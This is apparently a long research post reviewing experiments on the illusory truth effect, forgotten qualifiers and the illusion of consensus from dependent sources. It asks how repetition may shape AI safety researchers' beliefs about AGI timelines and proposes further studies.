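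The last comparison in the table is the least settled. Only five effects come from experiments in which one group rated repeated statements and another rated new ones, and the interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The suspicion that repetition has made AI safety researchers more confident than outsiders also involves comparing two such groups, so there is very little direct evidence on it. The usual design, in which each participant rates a mix of repeated and new statements, is more relevant to a single reader who weighs a familiar forecast of 2030 against an unfamiliar forecast of 2060.

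Many other features of the experiments made no reliable difference, including the format of the rating scale and the share of true statements on the list. Warning participants that some statements might be false did not reduce the effect, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the test. The effect was about the same for speech and text, and for online and laboratory studies. It was 0.46 for true statements, 0.33 for false ones, and 0.31 for statements that nobody could verify, but these differences could be due to chance. Showing each statement for more than five seconds the first time seemed to increase the effect, but that result depended on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing data.

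Only 43 of the 182 underlying studies had a low risk of bias, mainly because the researchers behind the others had not registered their plans in advance. The effect was not significantly different in the low-risk studies.

### Time and further repetition

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the same people for a month to see how long the effect lasts. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, a task that required reading each one but not judging its truth. They then rated 16 of these statements and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). After a day, a week and a month, they rated a different set of 32, again half repeated and half new. The analysis covered 567 people.

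| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

If the seven-point scale ran evenly from 0% to 100%, the difference would fall from about 11 percentage points to about two. This conversion is crude because the participants never stated a probability, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect. One passing encounter with a claim a month ago would matter far less than dropping the "if" in the earlier example of AGI by 2030, which added 25 points to the forecast.

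Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline. Their averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Henderson and colleagues provide better evidence about time because they compared the same people at different delays, whereas Ye and colleagues' averages come from different studies with different materials.

Forum readers, however, see popular claims many times, and the meta-analysis excluded experiments in which participants read a statement more than once before the test. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment on such repetition, people rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, each shown one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order. A week later, 51 of them rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones on a six-point scale. The repeated statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76, a much larger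 gap than Henderson and colleagues found after one week, even though Henderson's scale was longer. Hassan and Barber's second experiment used up to 27 repetitions.

In both experiments, ratings kept rising with further repetition, but by less each time, a pattern Hassan and Barber describe as logarithmic. On a curve of the kind they tested, 15 readings would raise a claim's rating four times as much as one reading, and another 16 would add only as much as the first. Most of the effect would therefore come early, while a newcomer is still getting to know a field. Hassan and Barber put all the repetitions in one session, so the curve may look different for a claim that somebody reads once a week for a year.

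Heavy repetition can also annoy readers. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated up to seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition made the statement more believable, but readers also saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them and so resisted it. An advocate who insists on the same date throughout an essay might provoke that reaction, though a dozen people who each mention the date in passing probably would not.

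### Claims that people have reason to reject

Many people in AI safety have taken a public position on AI timelines, so they have a view to defend, unlike people reading a trivia statement about giraffes. Experiments on conspiracy theories and climate change are somewhat closer to the case of AI timelines.

Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, followed up an experiment by Béna and colleagues in which repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theories had seemed less plausible from the start, which limits how much repetition can increase belief in them. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired 36 conspiracy statements with 36 false trivia statements that people had found equally plausible. For example, a claim that the assassination of John F. Kennedy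 was an organised conspiracy had about the same initial rating as a claim that Gotti was the criminal known as "Scarface".

The 296 participants, all American adults, rated how interesting they found half the statements and then immediately rated the truth of all 72 on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average truth rating by 0.08 points for conspiracy statements, from 2.83 to 2.91, and by 0.15 points for trivia, from 2.80 to 2.95. Both increases were tiny, even though the effect had no time to fade. The difference between the increases fell just short of statistical significance in the planned analysis (p = 0.061) and just reached it in another (p = 0.044). A third analysis favoured equal effects, but only by a factor of 1.7. Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition works about equally on both kinds of statement, but the increase for trivia was nearly twice as large, and the experiment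 cannot rule out a real difference of that size.

Yangxueqing Jiang, Norbert Schwarz and two colleagues tested whether repetition makes claims more believable even when they contradict people's convictions. Dolan (2024), in *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims, even for climate science advocates*, describes their two experiments, with 52 and 120 participants, most of whom accepted climate science. Participants read claims that agreed with climate science and claims typical of climate sceptics. After a short delay, they rated the truth of a mixture of old and new claims. Repetition raised the ratings of both kinds, even among the people most alarmed about climate change. These people still rated the scientific claims as much more likely to be true overall, so repetition had weakened their rejection of the sceptical claims but had not persuaded them.

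Schwarz told Dolan that the team had expected strong prior beliefs to weaken the effect and was surprised that they did not. The larger experiment had only 120 participants, so it could have missed a moderate weakening. Participants were also members of the public with no professional expertise in the subject, and they saw each claim only once before rating it. Still, the result counts against the idea that people are safe from repetition once they have made up their minds. It also suggests that repetition need not favour one side. If a forum discussed short and long timelines equally often, both might come to seem a little more plausible.

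### Does knowledge protect people?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised participants' truth ratings even for statements they had the knowledge to reject, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition has this effect only when people do not know the answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes judge a statement by how easy it is to process, even when they could have remembered the answer.

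Part of the case rested on comparing two models of how people decide whether to call a statement true. In the fluency-first model, a person says "true" straight away if the statement is easy to process, and searches their memory only if it isn't. In the knowledge-first model, the person searches their memory first, and relies on how easy the statement is to process only if they remember nothing useful. In both models, the person guesses if the statement isn't easy to process and they remember nothing useful.

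Let K be the chance that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads them to say "true", and G the chance that they guess "true". For a false statement, the models give:

Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows how often people would accept a false statement before and after repetition.

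| Model | No relevant knowledge (K = 0) | Strong knowledge (K = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency first | 55% → 60% | 14.5% → 24% |
| Knowledge first | 55% → 60% | 5.5% → 6% |

The models make the same predictions for people who know nothing relevant, but very different ones for people who know the answer. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

In December 2025, Shechter and Klauer argued in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* that this comparison had been unfair. The original knowledge-first model had more adjustable quantities than the data could determine. It also assumed that people can use their knowledge equally well to confirm a truth and to reject a falsehood, although rejecting a falsehood takes the extra step of recalling the correct fact and noticing that it conflicts with the statement. After they repaired the model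 and applied both versions to seven existing data sets, neither clearly performed better. They also questioned how well the participants in 2015 had known the answers, because a falsehood could count as "known" if 60% of a separate group had answered it correctly.

They then ran two new experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. The effect of repetition, again in standard deviations, was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the fluency-first model did not. Even so, repetition had a detectable effect on statements that almost everyone could see were false.

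In the second experiment, 126 German students read a hint before each statement. Some hints were helpful and others were irrelevant. One helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, and the statement that followed was about which of them is an aircraft without an engine. The helpful hints made people far better at telling true from false, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, although this time its own fit was poor. Shechter and Klauer have weakened the argument that ease overrides knowledge, but they have not shown that knowledge removes the effect.

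The dispute matters less for AI timelines because nobody can look up the year AGI will arrive. Even an expert is therefore closer to the left-hand column of the table, where both models predict the same increase. Knowledge could still help with claims about the present. A reader who remembers that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to the end of 2030 can reject the claim that he expects AGI in 2027, however familiar it sounds.

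### Who is affected, and whether they notice

Most people show the effect. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, 85% of participants rated repeated statements as truer, on average, than new ones. Intelligence does not seem to protect against the effect. Lesche and Stump cite research by De Keersmaecker and colleagues in which neither cognitive ability nor a preference for deliberate over intuitive thinking made a difference. Results are mixed for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait likely to be found on LessWrong. Two studies found that the trait did not matter, and a third found that it mattered only when participants had not been told that some statements were false.

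People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. Mattavelli, Bena and colleagues (2023), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, ran three experiments with 463 participants to test whether people expect repetition to sway others more than themselves. The first two experiments were inconclusive. The third had more participants and compared their predictions with their actual ratings two days later. Participants expected others to be more affected. They underestimated the effect in general, and especially in themselves, and their predictions were not significantly related to how much repetition had affected them.

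Surveying forum members about whether repetition has shaped their timelines will reveal little, because someone who has been strongly affected may answer "no", just as an unaffected person would.

### From trivia to AI timelines

Participants in these experiments typically rate dozens of unrelated claims in a few minutes, with nothing at stake and no way to ask where a claim came from. A forum member choosing a career may think about a single forecast for months. Higher stakes alone may make little difference, since Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the effect persists when researchers reward participants for accuracy. Discussion could matter more, because it brings in objections and sources that the experiments leave out.

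Some researchers also doubt that a higher truth rating reflects a belief that people would act on. A participant with nothing else to go on may rate an obscure statement by its familiarity and never think about it again. Henderson and colleagues themselves ask what an increase of 0.67 or 0.14 points means in practice. However, Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated exposure to false headlines made people more willing to share them. Sharing a headline is a much smaller step than leaving a doctorate, but it is enough to spread a claim.

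People who debate claims as they read have some protection. A commenter who asks what "AGI" means in a post, or gives their own probability, is evaluating the claim, which reduced the effect to 0.10 in the experiments. The protection might also last longer than two days on a forum, because someone who has written three paragraphs against a forecast is likely to remember why they disagreed. Participants in the experiments had little reason to remember how they rated a list of trivia. If members habitually question forecasts, repetition should affect them less than it affects casual readers of the news.

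But even people who enjoy debate encounter most claims without debating them. A grant assessor may read in the first line of an application that AGI is likely by 2030, and then spend an hour on whether the budget is realistic. That resembles an experiment with an unrelated task, where the effect was 0.42. Talks, podcasts and conversations also leave little time to judge each premise. People often encounter a claim again before the effect of the last mention has faded, and they may hear it from somebody new, which can make the view look popular as well as familiar. Forecasts are also uncertain, and repetition works best on statements that seem neither obviously true nor obviously false.

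Repetition would most likely increase confidence slightly, mostly among newcomers and people who encounter the claim as background to something else. An increase of a few percentage points could not by itself explain why the median forecast of someone like Lifland moved from about 2050 to 2035 in two years. But repetition could make a forecast feel familiar enough that people stop asking who made it and on what assumptions.

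Researchers could test this by giving forum members unfamiliar AI forecasts, placing some in mock grant applications and asking for a probability on the others. A week later, the same people would give probabilities for all of these forecasts and some new ones. If they rated only the forecasts from the grant applications as more probable than the new ones, the habit of judging claims would be a defence against repetition. If they rated both sets as more probable by the same amount, judging a forecast once would not protect people from the effect of hearing it again.

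## Experiments on whether qualifiers are remembered

If repetition makes a claim more credible, a qualifier such as "improbable" protects readers only if it still affects their judgement when they see the claim again. In the most direct test, participants saw claims described as improbable or impossible. Two days later, they rated those claims as truer than claims they had never seen. An average over several experiments is less discouraging, but it does not show that qualifiers work as intended.

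Readers notice such wording at first. In *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity*, Chuey, Luo and Markman showed adults headlines that presented information as a belief, such as what tortoise breeders believe about the popularity of tortoises. This wording made them rate the information as less objective and less likely to be true. Since readers seem to take in the qualifier at the time, those who later become too confident have probably forgotten or ignored it.

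### Improbable claims after two days

*When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* (Stanley, Yang and Marsh, 2019) reports four studies in which participants studied qualified statements and, two days later, rated the truth of those statements and some new ones. In the first study the qualifiers had opposite meanings, such as "certain" and "impossible", while in the other three every qualifier cast doubt on its statement. In all four studies, participants rated the statements they had studied as more likely to be true than the new ones.

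The three studies with only doubtful qualifiers are the most striking. Every statement participants studied came with a reason to doubt it, so they could have marked down any statement they recognised without remembering which qualifier went with it.

Three further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. Stanley and colleagues think that processing fluency overrode the qualifiers. If they are right, reminding people of a forecast's caveat may not be enough, because they would also have to use the caveat when they judge the forecast.

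The paper's title is stronger than its result, because a statement can seem truer than an unfamiliar one and still seem unlikely. The comparison with new statements also misses some of the harm of forgetting a qualifier. Suppose a reader would give an unfamiliar forecast a 30% chance, but a trusted author calls it improbable and puts it at 5%. A reader who remembers and accepts this should say about 5%. A reader who forgets the qualifier but finds the forecast slightly familiar might say 33%, which is only three points higher than for a new forecast but 28 points higher than the author intended.

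One objection is that participants may have had little reason to trust the qualifiers. The word "impossible" in a list of experimental materials isn't attributed to a known expert, whereas forum readers often know who wrote a caveat and why. Participants who ignored an anonymous qualifier might have paid attention to one from somebody they respected.

### A less discouraging average

The 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues includes experiments that gave participants a cue about whether each statement was true. With no cue, repetition had an effect of 0.43. When the cue indicated that a statement was false, the average effect was −0.18, so participants rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. The average conceals large differences between types of cue:

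| Cue at first reading | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Doubtful qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| Unreliable source | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Label, such as "false" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
| Immediate feedback that the statement is false | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
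| Later feedback that the statement is false | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

According to the supplement, the effect for doubtful qualifiers is 0.01, which is close to zero rather than a strong reversal. The main article's figure of −0.57 is the difference from statements with no cue. (Subtracting the no-cue effect of 0.43 from 0.01 gives −0.42, and the larger figure probably reflects adjustments for other differences between the studies.) The article also says that the result rests on seven effects, but the supplement lists ten, the number needed to reach the article's total of 40 for all cues of falsity.

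An effect of 0.01 means that doubtful qualifiers only cancelled the benefit of repetition, so participants found a claim they had seen called unlikely about as credible as one they had never seen. The results for later feedback show how much lower ratings can go when people learn that a claim is false and use that knowledge. So even on the more favourable estimate, participants had lost much of the qualifier's meaning by the time of the test.

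Words that express confidence did not clearly strengthen the effect of repetition either. The effect was 0.16 for statements with qualifiers such as "it is certain that", compared with 0.43 for statements without any cue. The 0.16 estimate is based on only seven effects, and its interval runs from −0.21 to 0.52.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be statistical. The interval around 0.01 is wide enough to include a modest increase like the one Stanley and colleagues found. Ye and colleagues' correction for small studies, which reduced their overall average from 0.57 to 0.37, could also have reduced a small positive average for doubtful qualifiers to near zero.

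Delay could explain more of the difference. Stanley and colleagues waited two days before testing, but in the meta-analysis, about three-quarters of the effects with a known delay came from same-day tests. If the qualifier experiments followed that pattern, many participants had little time to forget "unlikely". The supplement does not separate the qualifier results by delay, so this is a guess. It also fits poorly with the finding that the effect did not depend on whether participants remembered the qualifiers, unless people remember a qualifier after two days but no longer think to apply it.

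The type of cue also matters, because "unlikely" leaves more doubt about a statement than feedback that it is false. The meta-analysis counts feedback as later if it came after participants had read all the statements or at the start of the test, so it was fresher in their minds than a qualifier they had read at the beginning. Labels attached to individual statements at first reading did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition.

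The task participants do first could matter just as much. People who have to decide whether a statement is true must consider the word "improbable", while people who only study the statement can overlook it. Qualifiers might therefore help readers who use them immediately, but this benefit may fade, just as the protection from judging ordinary statements at first reading does.

Delay and task seem the most plausible explanations, but ten effects are too few to separate them. To separate them, researchers could give all participants the same qualified statements and ask only half the participants to judge the statements at first reading. They could then test both groups on some of the statements after ten minutes and on different ones after two days.

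### Remembering the source

A claim's source can qualify it as much as a hedge does. A forum member who reads "AGI by 2030" from somebody known for predicting early dates may discount the prediction, but can only do so later if they remember who made it.

In some experiments, participants learn that every statement from a source is true, or that every one is false. Repetition had an effect of 0.64 on statements from reliable sources and −0.21 on those from unreliable ones. Participants could apply one rule to everything a source said, which is easier than remembering a separate qualifier for each statement. Ye and colleagues caution that the benefit may depend on whether people recall the source when they judge a statement. Brashier and Marsh (2020) likewise conclude in *Judging Truth* that people can check a claim against what they remember about its source, but do not always do so.

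A sleeper effect occurs when a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember it but forget the reason they had to doubt it, or stop connecting the two. The result for improbable statements looks similar, but comparing them with new statements two days later cannot show whether belief rose over time. To test for a sleeper effect, researchers would also have to measure belief soon after the first reading.

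A sleeper effect can also occur without making a claim more credible than an unfamiliar one. Suppose familiarity adds 10 percentage points to a reader's belief in a forecast and distrust of its author subtracts 20, so that belief starts 10 points below what it would be for an unfamiliar forecast. If both influences shrink to a fifth of their size within a month, belief rises by eight points but is still two points below that level. The forecast would end up more credible than an unfamiliar one only if distrust faded faster than familiarity, and Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of familiarity fades a good deal within a month.

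### Claims that first appear as questions

Forum posts often have titles such as "Will AGI arrive by 2030?", which mention a forecast without asserting it. *Exposure to Headlines As Questions Reduces Illusory Truth for Subsequent Headlines* (Harris and Calvillo, 2022) reports two experiments in which reading headlines as questions did not increase later belief. Harris and Calvillo suggested that posting fake news as questions is harmless.

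Later experiments suggest that conclusion is too strong. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) used obscure claims, such as Bolivia having the world's largest lithium deposits. Participants saw each claim for a few seconds as a statement or a question, then rated the truth of old and new claims in the same session. In an experiment with 325 people, repetition had an effect on truth ratings of 1.04 standard deviations for statements and 0.31 for questions. The effect shrank by about as much when the questions reappeared as statements in the test, so the reduction came from how people first read them, not from difficulty in rating a question.

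The same researchers then gave 235 people a single list that mixed statements and questions. Repetition still had a larger effect on statements (0.31) than on questions (0.16), but the gap was much narrower. Forums also mix the two, so these smaller figures probably describe them better. The researchers also point out that an earlier experiment by Calvillo and Harris compared repeated questions with new statements, so it could not separate the effect of repetition from that of wording.

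Questions may work by making readers think of other answers. Someone who reads "Does Bolivia have the largest lithium deposits?" may wonder about Australia, and someone who reads "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" may consider 2040. An "if" could have a similar effect by making readers imagine that the condition fails. But these experiments tested people within minutes, so they do not show that the doubt would last two days.

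Some of the illusory truth effect also remains when claims are worded sensationally. In *You won't believe it!*, Béna, Rouard and Corneille (2023) asked 241 people to judge claims as true or false. The participants had already seen some of the claims, in either clickbait or ordinary wording. Earlier exposure increased the share of "true" judgements for both wordings, but less for clickbait.

### Stories and imagined futures

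Many claims about AI reach readers in a scenario, where a warning at the beginning has to cover everything that follows. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein gave participants coherent narratives that mixed true statements with statements explicitly marked as false. Participants later misremembered false statements as true, and the false information affected their judgements. Both effects occurred whether or not the researchers had distracted participants while they read, so inattention can't be the whole explanation for why people forget warnings.

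A number may be easier to set aside than a story. In online experiments that paid people for accuracy, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, found that false numerical information changed beliefs little or not at all, while false stories changed them substantially. A reader might therefore easily discard an outdated median and still be influenced by the scenario that illustrated it. The analogy is limited because a scenario is not false in the way those stories were. Its writers may consider the details improbable and still want it to affect how readers think.

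Imagining an event several times can make it seem more likely, at least when people are unsure about it. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) asked people to imagine events that might happen to them in the coming month. Participants imagined each event three times, for at least 15 seconds, and after each time rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen.

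In the first experiment, 32 people imagined plausible events that fitted their plans, such as a bike ride for a keen cyclist, and implausible events that did not. Repetition made the imagined events more detailed but did not change belief in either kind. The data were about 11 times more likely if repetition had no effect on belief in the plausible events than if it had one, and about seven times more likely for the implausible events.

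The second experiment compared events that 69 people felt certain about with events they were unsure of. Belief rose only for the uncertain events. By the third time, the odds of a higher rating were 1.75 times what they had been at first. For example, if 40% of the initial ratings were above some point on the scale, about 54% would be above it by the end. The increase disappeared when the researchers controlled for how easy the events were to imagine, or for how detailed they were, which suggests that repetition worked by making the events easier to picture.

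Most people are uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2030, so this result is more relevant to timelines than one about trivia. But people partly control whether they go to the cinema on Friday, and imagining the evening may help them decide to go, whereas readers of *AI 2027* cannot bring about its events in that way. The experiments also took place in a single session, so they do not show whether belief would stay higher afterwards.

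### What repeating an "if" might do

Psychologists do not appear to have repeated claims of the form "if X, then Y" and later tested belief in Y, and no one seems to have run such a test with repeated forecasts about technology. The experiments on doubtful qualifiers cannot substitute for these tests, because an "if" makes Y depend on X without implying that Y is unlikely. A reader can remember the condition and still believe Y because they think X is almost certain.

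The closest evidence concerns the implications of repeated claims. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,020 participants, who read some statements and later rated others that those statements implied were true or false. One misleading statement was that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger disaster of 1986. Readers have to infer that this conflicts with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. Reading such statements changed how participants rated the related ones, which they had not seen before.

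By the same reasoning, if people on a forum often repeat "scaling will continue", readers' belief in early AGI could increase even if no one repeats a date. Repeating the whole conditional might increase belief in the condition, in the link between the condition and AGI, or in the date on its own.

These possibilities lead to different forecasts. In the earlier example, the LessWrong author's overall forecast was 35%. If repetition raises the estimated chance that scaling continues by five percentage points, the overall forecast rises to 37.5%. Raising the estimated chance of AGI, given continued scaling, from 60% to 65% has the same effect. Forgetting the condition causes a much larger error, of 25 points.

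Mikell and Powell also describe experiments that help to separate the two theories of why repetition works. Unkelbach and Rom found that people responded faster to a statement that contradicted one they had read, but rated it as less true than a new statement, which favours the referential theory over the fluency theory. This finding is hard to reconcile with the result for "impossible" statements, which should have lost credibility for the same reason. Delay might again explain the difference, because in another of these experiments, by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, the participants who gave contradictions lower ratings were those who took the test immediately.

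An experiment on conditionals could use forecasts about technologies that participants know little about. Each forecast would appear with a condition, a probability, a "may" or no qualifier. Participants would read some forecasts once and others several times over a fortnight, in different texts. Some forecasts would be new to them at the test. The researchers would test participants on different forecasts after ten minutes, two days and a month.

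At each test, participants would give four probabilities: that the technology arrives by the date, that the condition holds, that the technology arrives if it holds, and that it arrives if it does not. Only then would they say which form of the forecast they had read, so that the memory question could not remind them of the "if" too early. For each forecast, the researchers would calculate:

Gap = P(Y) − [P(Y if X) × P(X) + P(Y if not X) × P(not X)]

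Someone who takes the condition into account should have a gap near zero, even if repetition has made them more confident that the condition will hold. If they have dropped the condition, they will give Y about the same probability as "Y if X", which produces a positive gap whenever the condition makes Y more likely. People are not perfectly consistent about probabilities, so the test would be whether the gap is larger for repeated conditional forecasts than for new ones.

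The experiment would need to use conditions that people consider roughly as likely to fail as to hold, so that dropping them produces a measurable gap. It would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average within-person difference of 0.15 standard deviations. If the gap grew with repetition among people who could still say that the forecast had an "if", the problem would be how they used the condition, not their memory of it.

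## Experiments on counting dependent sources as independent

A reader who remembers every qualifier can still misjudge how many people reached a conclusion independently. In experiments, people often count one source as several, especially when a claim is hard to check or when the speakers have all read one another. They do this much less when each speaker makes clear where the opinion came from.

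### One voice that sounds like several

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked 177 students to estimate how many New Jersey homeowners wanted to preserve open space. The students first read comments in favour, supposedly from a focus group of five homeowners. Those who read one comment from one man estimated support at 57%, on average. Three comments from three different men raised the estimate to 72%, and three comments from the same man raised it to 66%. Repetition by one man therefore raised the estimate about 60% as much as comments from two additional men did.

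Forgetting doesn't explain this. Of the 177 students, 137 correctly recalled how many people had spoken, and the pattern was the same among them.

According to the paper's summary, one person who gives an opinion three times has, on average, 90% of the influence of three people who each give it once. That figure compares the final ratings, not the increases, so it overstates the effect of repetition. By the same measure, the man who spoke only once had 79% of the influence of three people.

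Some of the increase could have been reasonable, because the three comments gave slightly different arguments. Students may also have assumed that a man would keep pressing a point only if the others agreed. Weaver and colleagues ruled out both explanations in a second experiment, with 305 students and an invented Belgian political party. Some students read one member's email once, while others read it three times on the same page, as though the email software had copied it by mistake. The copies raised estimated support for the member's position from 38% to 44%, even among students who knew they were reading copies of one person's message.

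The researchers attribute the effect to familiarity. In another experiment, students who had read three comments about open space were quicker to recognise related words, such as "tree" and "nature". But this speed explained only a small part of the effect. Controlling for it reduced the standardised link between repetition and estimated support from 0.17 to 0.14.

Repetition also affected advice. Sixty students imagined they were consultants advising the music company Napster on whether to hire its next chief executive from outside. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 3.45 after one employee had argued for an outside hire once. It averaged 4.55 both after one employee had done so three times and after three employees had each done so once. A grant assessor who keeps hearing the same argument from the same colleague might make a similar mistake about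 what others in the field want.

Knowing what a group thinks gives some protection against mistaking one member's repetition for wider support. In an experiment with 110 Harvard students, repeated calls by one member of a Belgian party for a more moderate position on abortion raised the students' estimate of support within the party from 43% to 63%. When the speaker was an American Republican, whose party's position the students already roughly knew, the estimate was 43% after one comment and 39% after three, a difference that could be due to chance.

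This protection can fade within minutes. At Princeton, where students generally opposed creating professional schools, participants read comments from a fellow student who wanted them. Three comments did not raise participants' estimates of support for such schools if they answered immediately. If they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article, three comments raised the estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. Likewise, a survey of colleagues' AI timelines may help a forum member only while they have it in mind.

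These experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, not how convincing it was. Weaver and colleagues cite an older study by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one student persuaded people no more than a single argument did. The student in the opening example, who says that most people in the field expect AGI by 2030, could overestimate how common that forecast is without believing it.

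### The illusion of consensus

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested belief directly. In their first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and a pessimistic article that cited a fifth. Another group read the same five articles, but the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A baseline group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

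The researchers ran four more experiments with the same structure and 240 new participants each. The table shows how far agreement rose above the baseline.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News about Japan, sources recalled before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
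| News about Japan, only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News about a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

In the first experiment, the two-point gap between the one-expert and four-expert conditions was well within what chance could produce. There was no reliable gap even among participants who could identify exactly which experts the articles had cited.

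A simple calculation shows how large the gap could have been. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and the economy is equally likely to improve or not. One optimist cancels the pessimist, which leaves three independent optimists:

P(improves) = 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If all four articles rely on the same optimist, one expert disagrees with one other and the answer is 50%. Participants gave agreement ratings of roughly 70 whether the articles relied on one expert or four. Such ratings are not probabilities, but on these assumptions participants trusted the single expert too much and the four experts too little.

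Participants might have had a good reason to trust the single expert, since an economist whom four journalists all consult may be unusually good. The experiment with student essays made this less plausible, because students cannot easily judge an economic forecast. It also gave the baseline group the same six facts, so the extra essays contained no new arguments. The result hardly changed, though participants may still have assumed that the students had picked the most persuasive source they could find.

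When asked in advance, 50% of participants said that articles with separate sources were more believable, 33% saw no difference, and 16% preferred articles that shared a source. Yousif and colleagues report that the illusion persisted even among those who found separate sources more believable, because the gap between 14 and 20 points was not statistically significant. But that comparison involved only about 40 people in each group, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 175 in each, so these participants may well have discounted the shared source a little.

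The experiment in which participants recalled the sources first also suggests partial discounting. After the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, the single expert was less convincing than four experts but more convincing than the baseline. A replication gave the same result.

Participants did take shared sourcing into account when the claim was a bear sighting. When four articles all quoted the same pupil who had seen the bear, participants believed the story little more than in the baseline. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking. AI timelines are such claims, and they resemble economic forecasts far more than bear sightings.

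### Do people notice a shared source?

Other researchers have disputed how general the illusion is. The open-science organisation FORRT records one attempt to replicate Yousif and colleagues and lists it as failed. The attempt comes from a 2023 collection of student replication projects by Boyce and colleagues. The failure could mean that participants trusted separate sources more, which would contradict the original finding, or that agreement between sources had no effect on them, which would leave the question open.

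Mercier and Miton (2019) found that people do discount shared sources. In their stories, according to *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020), three friends each say that a restaurant is not very good. In one version, each friend adds that Peter had found it disappointing, and participants then gave the friends' agreement less weight. Sulik and colleagues object that friends who mention Peter also seem to be repeating hearsay, while friends who mention nobody seem to have eaten there. Participants may simply have trusted first-hand experience more.

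In their own experiment, Sulik and colleagues avoided this problem by using cartoons. Their 200 participants estimated a candidate's chance of becoming mayor, then saw five townspeople form the opposite view while watching television. Either four of the five watched the same channel, or only two did. Participants moved about equally far towards the townspeople's opinion in both cases. The estimated difference was 1% of the distance between the two opinions, with a 95% interval from 6% in one direction to 4% in the other. It also made no difference whether the townspeople had chosen their channels or received them at random, which is some evidence against the idea that people trust a shared source because others selected it. However, participants may reasonably have assumed that different channels would report much the same news about a mayoral race.

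Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) made the independence of the sources easier to see. In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022), participants read tweets about an invented election. Four tweets predicted that one candidate would win and a fifth disagreed. The four tweets cited either four different polling companies or the same one, and participants found them more convincing when the companies were different. Participants knew what a poll measures and could see why four polls are better than one.

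Alister and colleagues suggest that participants in the economics experiments may have doubted that the four experts were independent, since economists tend to study the same data. If so, the participants were right to see little difference between four experts and one. This would explain why the two ratings were similar, but not why both were well above the baseline, because a reader who thought every expert relied on the same data should have learned little from the extra articles.

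Alister and colleagues tested when people notice a shared source by showing them tweets for or against twelve claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. Each participant rated a claim, read four tweets about it and rated it again. In the first experiment, with 111 participants, the tweets came from four people, who shared either the same news article or four different ones. In the second, with 109 participants, one person posted all four tweets. Participants moved towards the opinion in the tweets, but no further when the articles were different than when they were the same.

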